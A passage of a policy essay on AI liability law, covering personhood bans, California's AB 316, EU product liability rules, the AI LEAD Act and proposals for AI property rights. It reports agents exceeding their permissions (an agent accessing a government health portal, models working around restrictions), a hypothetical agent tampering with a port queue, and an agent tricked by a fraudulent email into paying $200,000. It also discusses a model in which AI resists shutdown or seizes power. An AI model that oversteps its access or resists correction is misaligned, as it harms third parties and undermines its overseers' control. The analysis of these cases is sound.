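NetChoice's objection about updates was stronger. The bill treated anyone who substantially modified a system as its developer, and NetChoice feared that a company could become liable for a whole system by fixing a security hole. The committee's version covered only changes to a system's capabilities, risk profile or intended uses, but a repair that makes a system safer changes its risk profile. The drafters could have exempted changes that only reduce risk, as a federal bill does.

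Missouri legislators began filing bills for 2027 on 1 December and may try again to regulate AI, according to Jackson and Kraske (2026) in *Missouri lawmakers may try to regulate AI, data centers and Flock cameras*. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that Ohio's legislature was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline.

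### Laws against the "AI did it" defence

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law is one short section and does not mention personhood. It passed its final vote in the state Assembly by 78 to 0 (LegiScan's *CA AB316*) and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law removes a defence but does not give victims a new claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis discusses it alongside the state's basic negligence rule, under which people must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. A victim still has to prove that failure or rely on another existing rule, such as product liability. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. They can also show that somebody else was partly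 to blame, according to AGORA's summary.

A developer cannot tell a jury that its AI agent acted on its own, but the exception for foreseeability lets it argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to act that way. The two arguments sound alike, but the permitted one is about what the developer knew and did, so the victim can answer it with test results, earlier complaints and the precautions that other companies take. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

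AB 316's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, predicted that the law would "hold up as the technology continues to evolve", according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). She has good reason to expect this, because the rule does not depend on what AI systems are or whether they are conscious.

Utah's legislature passed a similar but narrower rule in 2024, in the same session as its personhood ban. Under the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a business accused of violating the laws that Utah's consumer protection division enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. If a shop's chatbot invents a discount to attract customers, the shop cannot blame the chatbot. Unlike California's rule, Utah's does not cover ordinary lawsuits over accidents. The Act also provides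 that a person can be guilty of a criminal offence committed with the aid of generative AI or by intentionally prompting it.

Utah therefore has both kinds of law, and only the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act limits what a defendant can argue.

A proposal by Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, would both confirm that AI is not a person and prevent people from escaping criminal responsibility merely because they used AI to carry out a crime (Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). Criminal law already holds people responsible when they use other tools, or even other people, to commit crimes. For example, someone who tricks a courier into delivering drugs is guilty even though the courier carried them.

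Cases are harder when no human intended a crime. Suppose a trader tells an AI agent to make as much money as possible, and the agent manipulates a share price. Market manipulation normally requires intent, which the trader may not have had. A rule that people cannot escape liability by using AI does not remove the need to prove intent. Kentucky could instead make it an offence to let an AI agent trade while recklessly ignoring the risk that it will manipulate the market. That law would not need to mention personhood.

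### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. The victim's claim is against the companies that made or supplied the product, so it doesn't depend on whether the AI system is a legal person.

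A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that later arise from software updates under their control. These rules make it much harder for manufacturers to avoid liability by blaming an AI system for changing its behaviour.

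The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case, which matters for AI because a victim can rarely find the fault inside a neural network. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or caused the harm, the court can presume this if the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

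Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries may limit this defence. The standard is demanding, and a developer that failed to run an available test cannot meet it just because the result would have surprised its engineers.

The directive's biggest limitation is that it covers only some kinds of harm. Only human beings can claim, and only for losses that result from death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the destruction of data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes, though the wording of the two exclusions differs. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as money sent to the wrong account.

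In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, which could have helped people claim for financial losses in countries that allow such claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules still depend on the national laws of the EU's 27 member states.

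### A federal bill that covers financial loss

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal right to sue over harm from AI (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). Their bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the tracking page *AI LEAD Act* on wtfvote.us lists no later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

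The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises about a product. Even careful developers would be liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in it, so a developer could not argue that such behaviour was never part of the design. But someone who claims that a design was defective would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

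A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek reimbursement from the developer. This would give victims someone to sue in America if the developer were abroad.

The bill defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, as does Illinois's *SB3502*. It would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

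The federal bill defines "developer" to include whoever "owns" an AI system, a flaw that mirrors Ohio's definition of "owner", which includes whoever creates one. A business that bought an AI system outright could therefore legally be its developer without having written any code. The bill protects businesses that license a system, but it does not clearly protect those that buy one.

### A $200,000 payment to a fraudster

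Suppose a small building company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. A software vendor runs the agent on its own servers and charges $500 a month. The contract limits the vendor's liability to twelve months' fees, or $6,000.

One day the agent receives an email from a fraudster who poses as the builder's timber supplier and gives new bank details. The agent had rejected hundreds of similar emails in tests, but an unusual attachment causes it to skip its checks, which nobody had foreseen. It sends the fraudster $200,000. The fraudster disappears, and the builder still owes the real supplier. The builder's bank will probably refuse a refund because the builder's own authorised system gave the instruction.

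The loss then bankrupts the builder. A homeowner who had paid a deposit for an extension gets neither the extension nor a refund, and considers suing the vendor.

| Rules | Could the builder recover from the vendor? | Could the homeowner recover from the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's HB 469, if enacted | Doubtful, unless the vendor counts as an "owner" | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| California's AB 316 and existing law | Probably no more than $6,000 | Probably not |
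| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No |
| AI LEAD Act, if enacted | Perhaps not, because the bill may not let companies sue | Possibly, if the agent's design was defective or careless |

Under the Ohio bill, the builder is responsible for the loss because it "directed or employed" the agent. It could argue that the agent was defective, but the bill applies "principles of product liability", and Ohio's product liability statute does not treat economic loss alone as harm. The builder's best argument would be that the vendor is also an owner, since the vendor created the agent and operates it on its own servers. The bill has no rule for dividing a loss between two responsible companies, and it leaves the $6,000 cap in place.

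AB 316 would prevent a vendor in California from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the vendor would hardly need that argument. American courts usually apply the contract to purely financial losses between businesses, and this contract caps the claim at 3 percent of the loss. The cap might not protect a grossly negligent vendor. It does not bind the homeowner, who never agreed to it, but courts seldom let people sue over purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

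If a court did allow a negligence claim, the vendor could argue that the failure was unforeseeable. But courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Nobody foresaw that this attachment would confuse the agent, but anyone selling software that pays invoices should expect fake ones. The vendor could have made the agent telephone the supplier or ask a human before accepting new bank details. The vendor could reply that the builder should have set a payment limit. If a jury blamed the vendor for 60 percent of the loss and the builder for 40 percent, the vendor would owe $120,000.

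The EU directive would not help either victim, because the builder is a company and both lost only money. They would have to rely on national law, which varies. French law is fairly open to claims for financial loss, while German accident law generally is not. However, German courts often strike liability caps out of standard contracts, even between businesses. If a similar AI agent had controlled the homeowner's boiler and started a fire, the homeowner could have claimed under the directive for the damage to the house.

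The AI LEAD Act comes closest to covering the loss, but the builder might have no claim under it for its own $200,000. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. The homeowner, as an individual with a financial injury, could sue the vendor and argue that an extra check on new bank details was a reasonable alternative design. The vendor would answer that it harmed the builder, not the homeowner, so the homeowner would have to prove a close enough link. If Congress wants to protect small businesses, as the bill's opening findings suggest, it should add them to the list of those who can sue.

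None of these outcomes depends on a personhood ban. The builder's main obstacles to recovering its losses are the liability cap in its contract and the rules on purely financial loss. Both would remain even if every state declared that AI is not a person.

### Is a ban needed to stop blame-shifting?

A legislature can deal directly with each method of avoiding responsibility. It can bar defendants from blaming the harm on the AI system's autonomy, as California has done. It can also restrict liability caps, as the AI LEAD Act would, and let courts hold a parent company liable if it deliberately underfunds its subsidiary.

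If a court someday recognised an AI agent as a legal person, the vendor in the example might argue that the agent should pay. A ban would prevent that argument, but a legislature could achieve the same result by providing that developers and users remain liable for an AI system's acts whatever its legal status. That rule would also cover an AI system that had become a legal person in another country, and the court would not have to decide whether to recognise that status.

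## Will these rules change what developers build?

By itself, a ban on AI personhood gives developers no reason to build anything differently. Liability rules can give them one, because a company usually takes care to prevent harm if it would have to pay for that harm, is able to reduce it and has enough money to lose. But so far, the best-documented responses to AI liability are in contracts and insurance policies, and there is much less evidence that developers have changed the AI systems themselves.

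### A precaution that costs $8,000

Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss, for an expected loss of $20,000 a year. For $8,000 a year, the developer could add a check that cuts the chance to 0.5 percent and the expected loss to $5,000. The check is worth adding because it saves $15,000 in expected harm. A second check at the same price that cut the chance only to 0.4 percent would not be worth adding, because it would save just $1,000 more. Shavell (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that the usual aim in the economics of accidents is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

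A developer that has to pay for all the harm will add the first check out of self-interest. If only the user is liable, the developer gains nothing by adding it unless buyers will pay more for a safer system, which they won't do if they can't tell it from a risky one.

Even well-informed buyers may not pay enough to make safety work worthwhile for developers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, which bear all the costs of accidents. The developer spends some money on safety because it can charge more for a safer system. But it spends that money before it negotiates the fee, and its customers keep part of the gain. If the developer in the example could capture only half of the $15,000, it would skip the $8,000 check because it would get back only $7,500. Tsoy's result is mathematical and covers everyday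 errors, not catastrophes.

A developer can also avoid the cost by having too little money to pay it. Suppose it runs the system through a subsidiary that holds $200,000. The subsidiary can lose only $200,000, however much a court awards, so the check would reduce its expected payments from $4,000 to $1,000. That $3,000 saving is less than the check costs, so the subsidiary skips it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that it treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets.

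| Who bears the loss | What the developer or subsidiary saves by adding the check | Does it spend the $8,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with ample assets | $15,000 | Yes |
| User, and the price ignores the risk | Nothing | No |
| User, and the developer captures half the benefit | $7,500 | No |
| Subsidiary holding $200,000 | $3,000 | No |
| Insurer that covers everything and can verify the check | About $15,000 in premiums | Yes |
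| Insurer that covers everything but cannot verify the check | Nothing | No |

The table assumes that whoever is liable pays whether or not it was careless. If liability depends on fault, a subsidiary that adds the check may owe nothing, so it gains more from adding it. The check then becomes worthwhile once the subsidiary has assets of $400,000, rather than about $533,000. But a careful developer does not pay for the remaining $5,000 of expected harm, so it might run a system that earns it only $3,000 a year after the cost of the check, even though society would be better off without the system.

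### Which clauses would change the calculation

A personhood ban changes none of the figures in the table. California's law against the "AI did it" defence changes them only if that defence would otherwise have succeeded. The European Union's product liability rules do more to put a solvent developer in the table's first row, but only for the kinds of harm they cover.

Clauses in Ohio's and Missouri's bills would let victims pursue the parent company of an underfunded subsidiary, for example by proving that somebody underfunded it on purpose. The check would pay for itself only if the parent expected victims to succeed at least about 42 percent of the time. If intent is hard to prove, the clauses may not change the parent's decision.

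Compulsory insurance does not depend on proving anyone's intentions. An insurer that covered the whole loss would charge about $20,000 a year without the check and $5,000 with it, plus its own costs. The subsidiary would not buy full cover voluntarily, because four fifths of the payout would go towards losses it could never be made to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that insurance must be compulsory to correct the problem for the most advanced AI.

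The insurer also has to be able to see whether the developer is careful. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory cover weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot see this. In the example, the subsidiary would lose even its $3,000 incentive to add the check. An insurance mandate can also keep useful companies with little money out of the market. Ohio's bill does not require insurance.

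Liability is also a problem for people who give their software away, because they cannot add the expected damages to the price. The Ohio Capital Journal reported that Cory Scott, the cybersecurity expert who testified on Ohio's bill, said extending product liability to software could be prohibitive for open-source developers and asked for an exemption. An exemption would keep free software available, but its users or the people they harm would bear the losses.

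### Ohio's clause on "aligned" AI

In AI research, an aligned system is one that reliably does what its developers or users intend. Under section 1357.10 of the Ohio General Assembly's bill, labelling a system "aligned" does not "on its own" reduce anyone's liability. Owners also remain responsible for "demonstrating adequate safety features and risk controls" that match the harm the system could do.

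The clause could discourage safety work if developers misread it to mean that courts will ignore such work. Because the clause says "on its own", a developer can still present test results, records of past failures and the precautions it took. Safety work that prevents accidents also saves a liable developer money, even if no court gives it credit.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that courts should treat a system's safety design as evidence of how careful its developer was, because developers would then reduce their liability by investing in safety. Ohio's clause is compatible with that approach because developers can still prove that a system is safe, though they can't rely on the word "aligned".

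The sentence about owners could improve safety work. A hospital that might have to demonstrate adequate controls has a reason to ask for test results before it buys a system, and a developer with good results could charge more. But the bill does not define "adequate" or require developers to give their customers any information. Scott suggested making companies disclose how they modelled risk during development, which would be more useful than the bill's general instruction to prioritise safety. Without a requirement like this, many owners would probably collect reassuring documents they cannot check.

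*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite of Ohio's approach. It would protect developers of the most advanced AI from accident claims over users' misuse. If the $1,000,000 loss came from misuse, a protected developer would save nothing by adding the check, so the private overseers would have to require it. The proposal also includes a weaker version as an option, in which courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care but victims could prove otherwise. That version would preserve more of the developer's incentive to add the check.

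### Contracts that pass the risk to customers

The strongest evidence of how developers handle liability comes from their contracts. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of 86 widely available AI tools:

- 73 try to rule out claims that the provider was negligent.
- 72 cap or fix the damages a user can recover, in one case at $50.
- 84 exclude or limit warranties, which makes it harder to hold a company to a claim that its product is safe.
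- 75 require users to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses when somebody else sues it.

Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms, and large customers can negotiate better ones. But the indemnities could defeat a law that makes developers liable. If the AI system in the example injured a stranger, the stranger could sue the developer, who could demand the $1,000,000 from the user. If the user could pay, the developer would again save nothing by adding the check. A legislature that wants developers to pay therefore has to restrict indemnities as well as caps on damages.

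Business customers are often little better protected. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) reports that they usually bear the risk of what an AI agent does unless they negotiate hard. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites a study in which 17 percent of AI contracts promised that the product would work as documented, compared with 42 percent of contracts for other online software.

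The customer is often the wrong party to bear the risk. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit and Blankvoort, 2026), a study of six AI services, found that the terms made users solely responsible for outputs, although users had no information about how the model worked and no control over it. A user can check an answer but cannot retrain the model. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* compares AI agents to outsourcing, where the contractor normally guarantees its staff's performance. Similar guarantees would give AI companies a direct reason to prevent errors, but the law firm reports that such guarantees are uncommon in standard contracts for AI agents.

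Some contract terms do encourage care. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises to cover certain claims against business customers over its systems' output, but not if the customer switched off or ignored the relevant safety features. This gives customers a reason to leave those features on.

Software companies used caps and disclaimers long before any state banned AI personhood, so these terms are not a response to the bans.

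### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers' responses are also well documented, but their effect on developers is less clear. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses from AI because they did not mention it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count of 4,078 records of such exclusions in insurers' filings with state regulators by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count covers 49 states and the District of Columbia, so the exclusions are not a reaction to four states' personhood bans.

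A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many customers' policies include one. One of the people who wrote the exclusions told Insurance Journal (2026) he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Some insurers may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The insurer then faces thousands of similar claims at once, and has few past losses on which to base a premium.

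The broadest insurance exclusion covers any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. If a builder used AI for one cost estimate, the insurer could refuse a later claim on the whole project. Some customers may demand safer systems or better contracts. Others may take the risk, and a customer with few assets is then in much the same position as the subsidiary in the example.

An insurance policy that expressly covers AI could give policyholders a discount for being careful, if the insurer inspects the system and adjusts the premium. A policy that excludes AI offers no such discount. Some British insurers have started to write AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. No developer is yet known to have redesigned a product to get cheaper insurance.

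### Records of human work, and human approval

The clearest example of a legal rule changing an AI product comes from copyright, which requires a human author. The US Copyright Office initially refused to register *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image Kent Keirsey made with Invoke's software. It registered the image after Invoke sent an explanation and a time-lapse video of him at work, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement?* (2025). Invoke (2025) then announced a "Provenance Records" tool to help other artists document what they had done.

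That is only one company, and the evidence on patents is weaker. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) tells companies to document what humans contributed. AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* recommends recording what the human conceived, how they used AI and how they refined its output. Many research companies probably follow this advice, since they could lose a patent without these records, but the advice itself doesn't show that they do. The records also make it easier to trace who did what, but they don't make the AI system safer.

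There is even less evidence that liability has led developers to make AI agents seek human approval. OpenAI's terms tell users to check outputs, "including using human review as appropriate", and some AI agents ask before they spend money. Developers might add these checks to prevent mistakes, reassure customers or shift the blame, and no known study separates these motives.

Human approval reduces harm only if the person has the time and information to spot a mistake. An accountant who sees that a supplier's bank details have changed can call the supplier to check, but one who has to approve 400 payments an hour has little time to check any of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the person who approves the last step may be exposed to liability while the designer of the faulty component is not. Lawmakers who require human approval should therefore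 keep the developer liable too. Otherwise, the developer could comply by adding an approval button without giving the person enough time or information to catch mistakes.

### Choosing where to register

Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies and Argentina's proposal for ownerless ones suggest that governments may compete to host such businesses. Neither is law, so no company can yet have moved to take advantage of either one, and the evidence is limited to drafts and officials' statements.

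The place of registration seldom decides which accident law applies, so it mainly affects how much money a victim can collect. Suppose one jurisdiction requires an AI-run company to hold $600,000 and another requires $50,000. For a company holding only the minimum, adding the $8,000 check would save $9,000 in the first jurisdiction but $750 in the second. If enough companies chose the second, the first would be under pressure to lower its requirement.

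Business partners can protect themselves by refusing to deal with a thinly funded company or by demanding a guarantee from its owner. To protect strangers, the state where the company operates could require insurance, as states generally do for cars. That rule would apply even if the company was registered elsewhere.

### The four personhood bans

No developer is known to have changed a product because of the bans in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. This is unsurprising because the four laws place no duties on developers and mostly confirm existing law.

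TechNet's reported objections to the Ohio bill fit this picture, since they concerned the parts that could cost its members money.

The bans could affect developers' incentives in future by preventing a court from making an AI system liable in its developer's place. If an AI system had $200,000 of its own, it would create the same problem as the subsidiary, because the developer could skip the check and leave the system to pay. Keeping developers liable whatever the system's legal status could also prevent this and, unlike a ban, could give them a reason to take care now.

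## Will these laws still work when AI systems act more independently?

Laws that bar AI systems from particular roles will mostly keep working, because they do not depend on how closely anyone supervises the system. An AI agent that runs for a year without instructions still cannot marry or be an inventor. The rules on who pays for harm are less likely to keep working, because it is harder to prove that a person or company was careless when an AI agent does something nobody planned. Some scholars argue that giving capable AI systems a few legal rights would make people safer, but there are serious objections.

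### Agents that went beyond their instructions

AI agents already do things nobody asked them to do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). It was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

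Nobody disputes which company built each agent. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). But attributing the agent's acts to OpenAI does not settle what OpenAI did wrong. Computer-crime laws usually punish people who access a computer system knowing they have no permission, and there is no sign that any human knew what the agent was doing. A claim for damages would need a measurable loss, which is hard to show when an agent has only looked at files.

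A duty to report such incidents quickly would have helped Australia more than any rule about personhood. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) found emails and texts showing delays inside the government too. The long bills in Ohio and Missouri contain reporting duties, but the four enacted bans do not.

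These incidents also weaken the defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm. After 2026, few developers will be able to argue that an agent getting round an access restriction was unforeseeable.

### Harm that nobody intended

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book unloading slots at a port. The agent discovers that the port's system accepts altered requests and uses one to move a competitor's container to the back of the queue. The competitor's fruit rots, at a cost of $300,000. Nobody told the agent to tamper with anything, and it had never done so in tests.

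The competitor knows whom to sue but may still lose, because it has to prove that someone was careless. If the freight company bought a well-tested agent, limited its access and checked its bookings, it may have done nothing wrong. The competitor would then bear the whole loss, even though the freight company got the earlier slot.

A legislature could fix this by making a company liable for its AI agent's act whenever it would have been liable for the same act by an employee. If a clerk tampered with the queue to help the freight company, the company would often be liable, however carefully it had trained the clerk. It seems unfair that the company could escape that liability by replacing the clerk with software. Under this rule, the competitor would not have to prove that anyone could have predicted the tampering, and the freight company could insure against the liability. The rule would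 fit with all four bans because the company, not the AI system, would owe the money.

### When nobody can find an owner

That rule fails if there is no company to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability rule, including negligence and product liability, and finds that all five fail when nobody can identify a developer or a deployer. The abstract of the paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026).

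*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, describes how an AI agent could earn enough money to pay for its own servers, keep running for years after its owner dies, and then harm someone. The paper suggests maritime law as a model. Under that law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. If the agent had a limited form of personhood, a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software.

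A court may not need to treat an ownerless AI agent as a legal person to seize its money. Alexander and colleagues point out that lawsuits against objects do not treat the objects as responsible for anything. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the court had authority to decide who could possess the casks, and such a ruling binds everyone with an interest in them. A legislature could let courts seize an agent's money on the same basis, even in Utah.

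Seizure would also work less well than it does for ships. A ship may be worth millions and cannot sail while under arrest, but an AI agent might hold $2,000, and a copy of it could start running elsewhere the same afternoon. Making the agent a legal person would not give it more assets to seize. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood alone would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

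Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and lorries. Someone would have to register each agent, prove who is responsible for it, show that they can pay for any harm it causes, and keep records of what happens to it. The authorities could also suspend an agent, which is the most useful power when the owner is missing, because even an ownerless agent has to run on somebody's computer. A law could require companies that rent out servers to refuse unregistered agents and cut off any they discover. Such a law would not reach agents on stolen or foreign servers, and it would not compensate people who had already been harmed. Many countries pay the victims of uninsured drivers from a fund financed by insurers, and a levy on AI developers could finance a similar fund.

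Several other proposals start with registration. *We Need Better Infrastructure to Govern AI Agents*, an article in AI Frontiers, recommends IDs that let people trace harm to a responsible party. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* would offer limited liability as an incentive to register, but let courts disregard it when owners abuse it.

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib explain how their human-owned, AI-run "A-corp" would work. The government would issue each company a secure digital key, which an AI agent would need to spend the company's money. An agent with the key would have a reason to supervise any other agents it used, because their mistakes could deprive it of resources it needs. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib contrast this with a bill that Argentina's government sent to its Congress on 29 May 2026. The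 bill would make an "Automated Company" liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents cause, but has no registry or keys to help a victim find out which company's agent was involved.

One weakness of the A-corp is that its money belongs to a human owner. *How to Count AIs* concedes that if the AI agent's goals differ from the owner's, the owner will not want to let the agent spend the company's assets on its own goals. A fine would then hurt the owner more than the agent. That gives the owner a useful reason to choose a safer agent, but it may not deter the agent itself.

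### The argument for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go further and would let some AI systems own property, make contracts and sue in their own right. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They focus on future systems that can pursue long-term plans, have goals that partly conflict with ours, and could either defeat humanity or lose to it.

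Under current law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do so if a replacement would serve the company's goals better. The AI system has a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its own goals once deleted. Salib and Goldstein use illustrative numbers to model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the system down counts as an attack by humans.

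| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

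Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. Such a right would disadvantage humans, so they may later revoke it, and the AI could not count on it. Sometimes no version of the right would satisfy both sides. Suppose humans would gain only 3,999 by attacking a peaceful AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to fighting, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone and collect 3,000, but then it would attack.

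A peace treaty would not work, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals. An AI system could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and whichever side failed to deliver would owe damages. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

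Property rights are necessary because a contract is worthless to an AI system if others can confiscate what it earns. The right to sue matters because people could otherwise threaten to damage the system unless it accepted a bad deal. Salib and Goldstein would not grant rights to self-improvement, reproduction or comprehensive privacy, because they think these would make humans less safe. They take no firm position on voting.

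They would also attach duties to these rights. An AI system might have to log how it uses computing power, and it could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

The argument assumes that humans will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do a tax return in half an hour. That would take $500 of billable time, so the lawyer saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower. An AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. But Salib and Goldstein accept that the trade would fail if electricity were the scarce resource, because people need energy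 to live, and the AI would do better to seize the power supply.

### How well the argument holds up

The arithmetic depends on both sides expecting to trade for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that the parties value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades, which is too optimistic. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each trade that trading will end for good. The parties can then expect 1,000 trades on average, worth 3,000 in total, so attacking for 5,000 is better. With these numbers, peace is the better choice only if the chance is below 6 in 10,000. Very frequent trading could meet that condition, but an AI system that expects its developer to replace it next year might not think peace worthwhile.

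Even in the best case, peace is not the only stable outcome, because attacking first is still rational if each side expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that granting rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. That evidence is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI systems, which could copy themselves and might become vastly more capable than humans within a few years.

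Peace could also come on terms that are bad for humans. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40 percent from fighting. Each would accept a deal that gave it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, it would expect 72 percent from fighting and humans only 8 percent. A peace deal that left humans with 10 percent would still be rational for both.

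*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that humans and AI systems could cooperate, but that the conditions for it do not exist today. Developers cannot tell what goals their systems have, and AI systems have no reason to believe that humans care about their welfare and no way to respond when a human breaks a deal. A right to sue would help AI systems respond to a broken deal, but it would not help humans enforce a deal against systems stronger than themselves, which the paper considers impossible.

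Salib and Goldstein's most important assumption is that conflict is almost certain if AI systems have no rights. They conclude from it that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. They also describe how rights could increase it, since an AI system could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared humans. If developers can keep control through testing, monitoring and retraining, rights would add that danger when there was no war to prevent.

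The incidents of 2026 give little support for AI property rights. The Medicare agent was working on a research task, and nothing suggests that it wanted resources of its own. Stricter limits on its access might have kept it out of the portal, but owning a bank account would not have.

The AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether companies could profitably build AI systems that have rights. Investors would have little reason to pay for a system that kept everything it earned. The law could entitle them to a share of the earnings, but a large share would leave the AI system with less reason to cooperate.

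*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems permanent ownership of their computing power and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In response to the worry that a system with these rights might turn on humans, the paper argues that AI systems would also want legal protection from one another. But if no court could take away a system's computing power, the law would lose its best means of punishing the system. Salib and Goldstein's version is safer because an AI system would have something to lose.

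### Duties without rights, or rights like a human's

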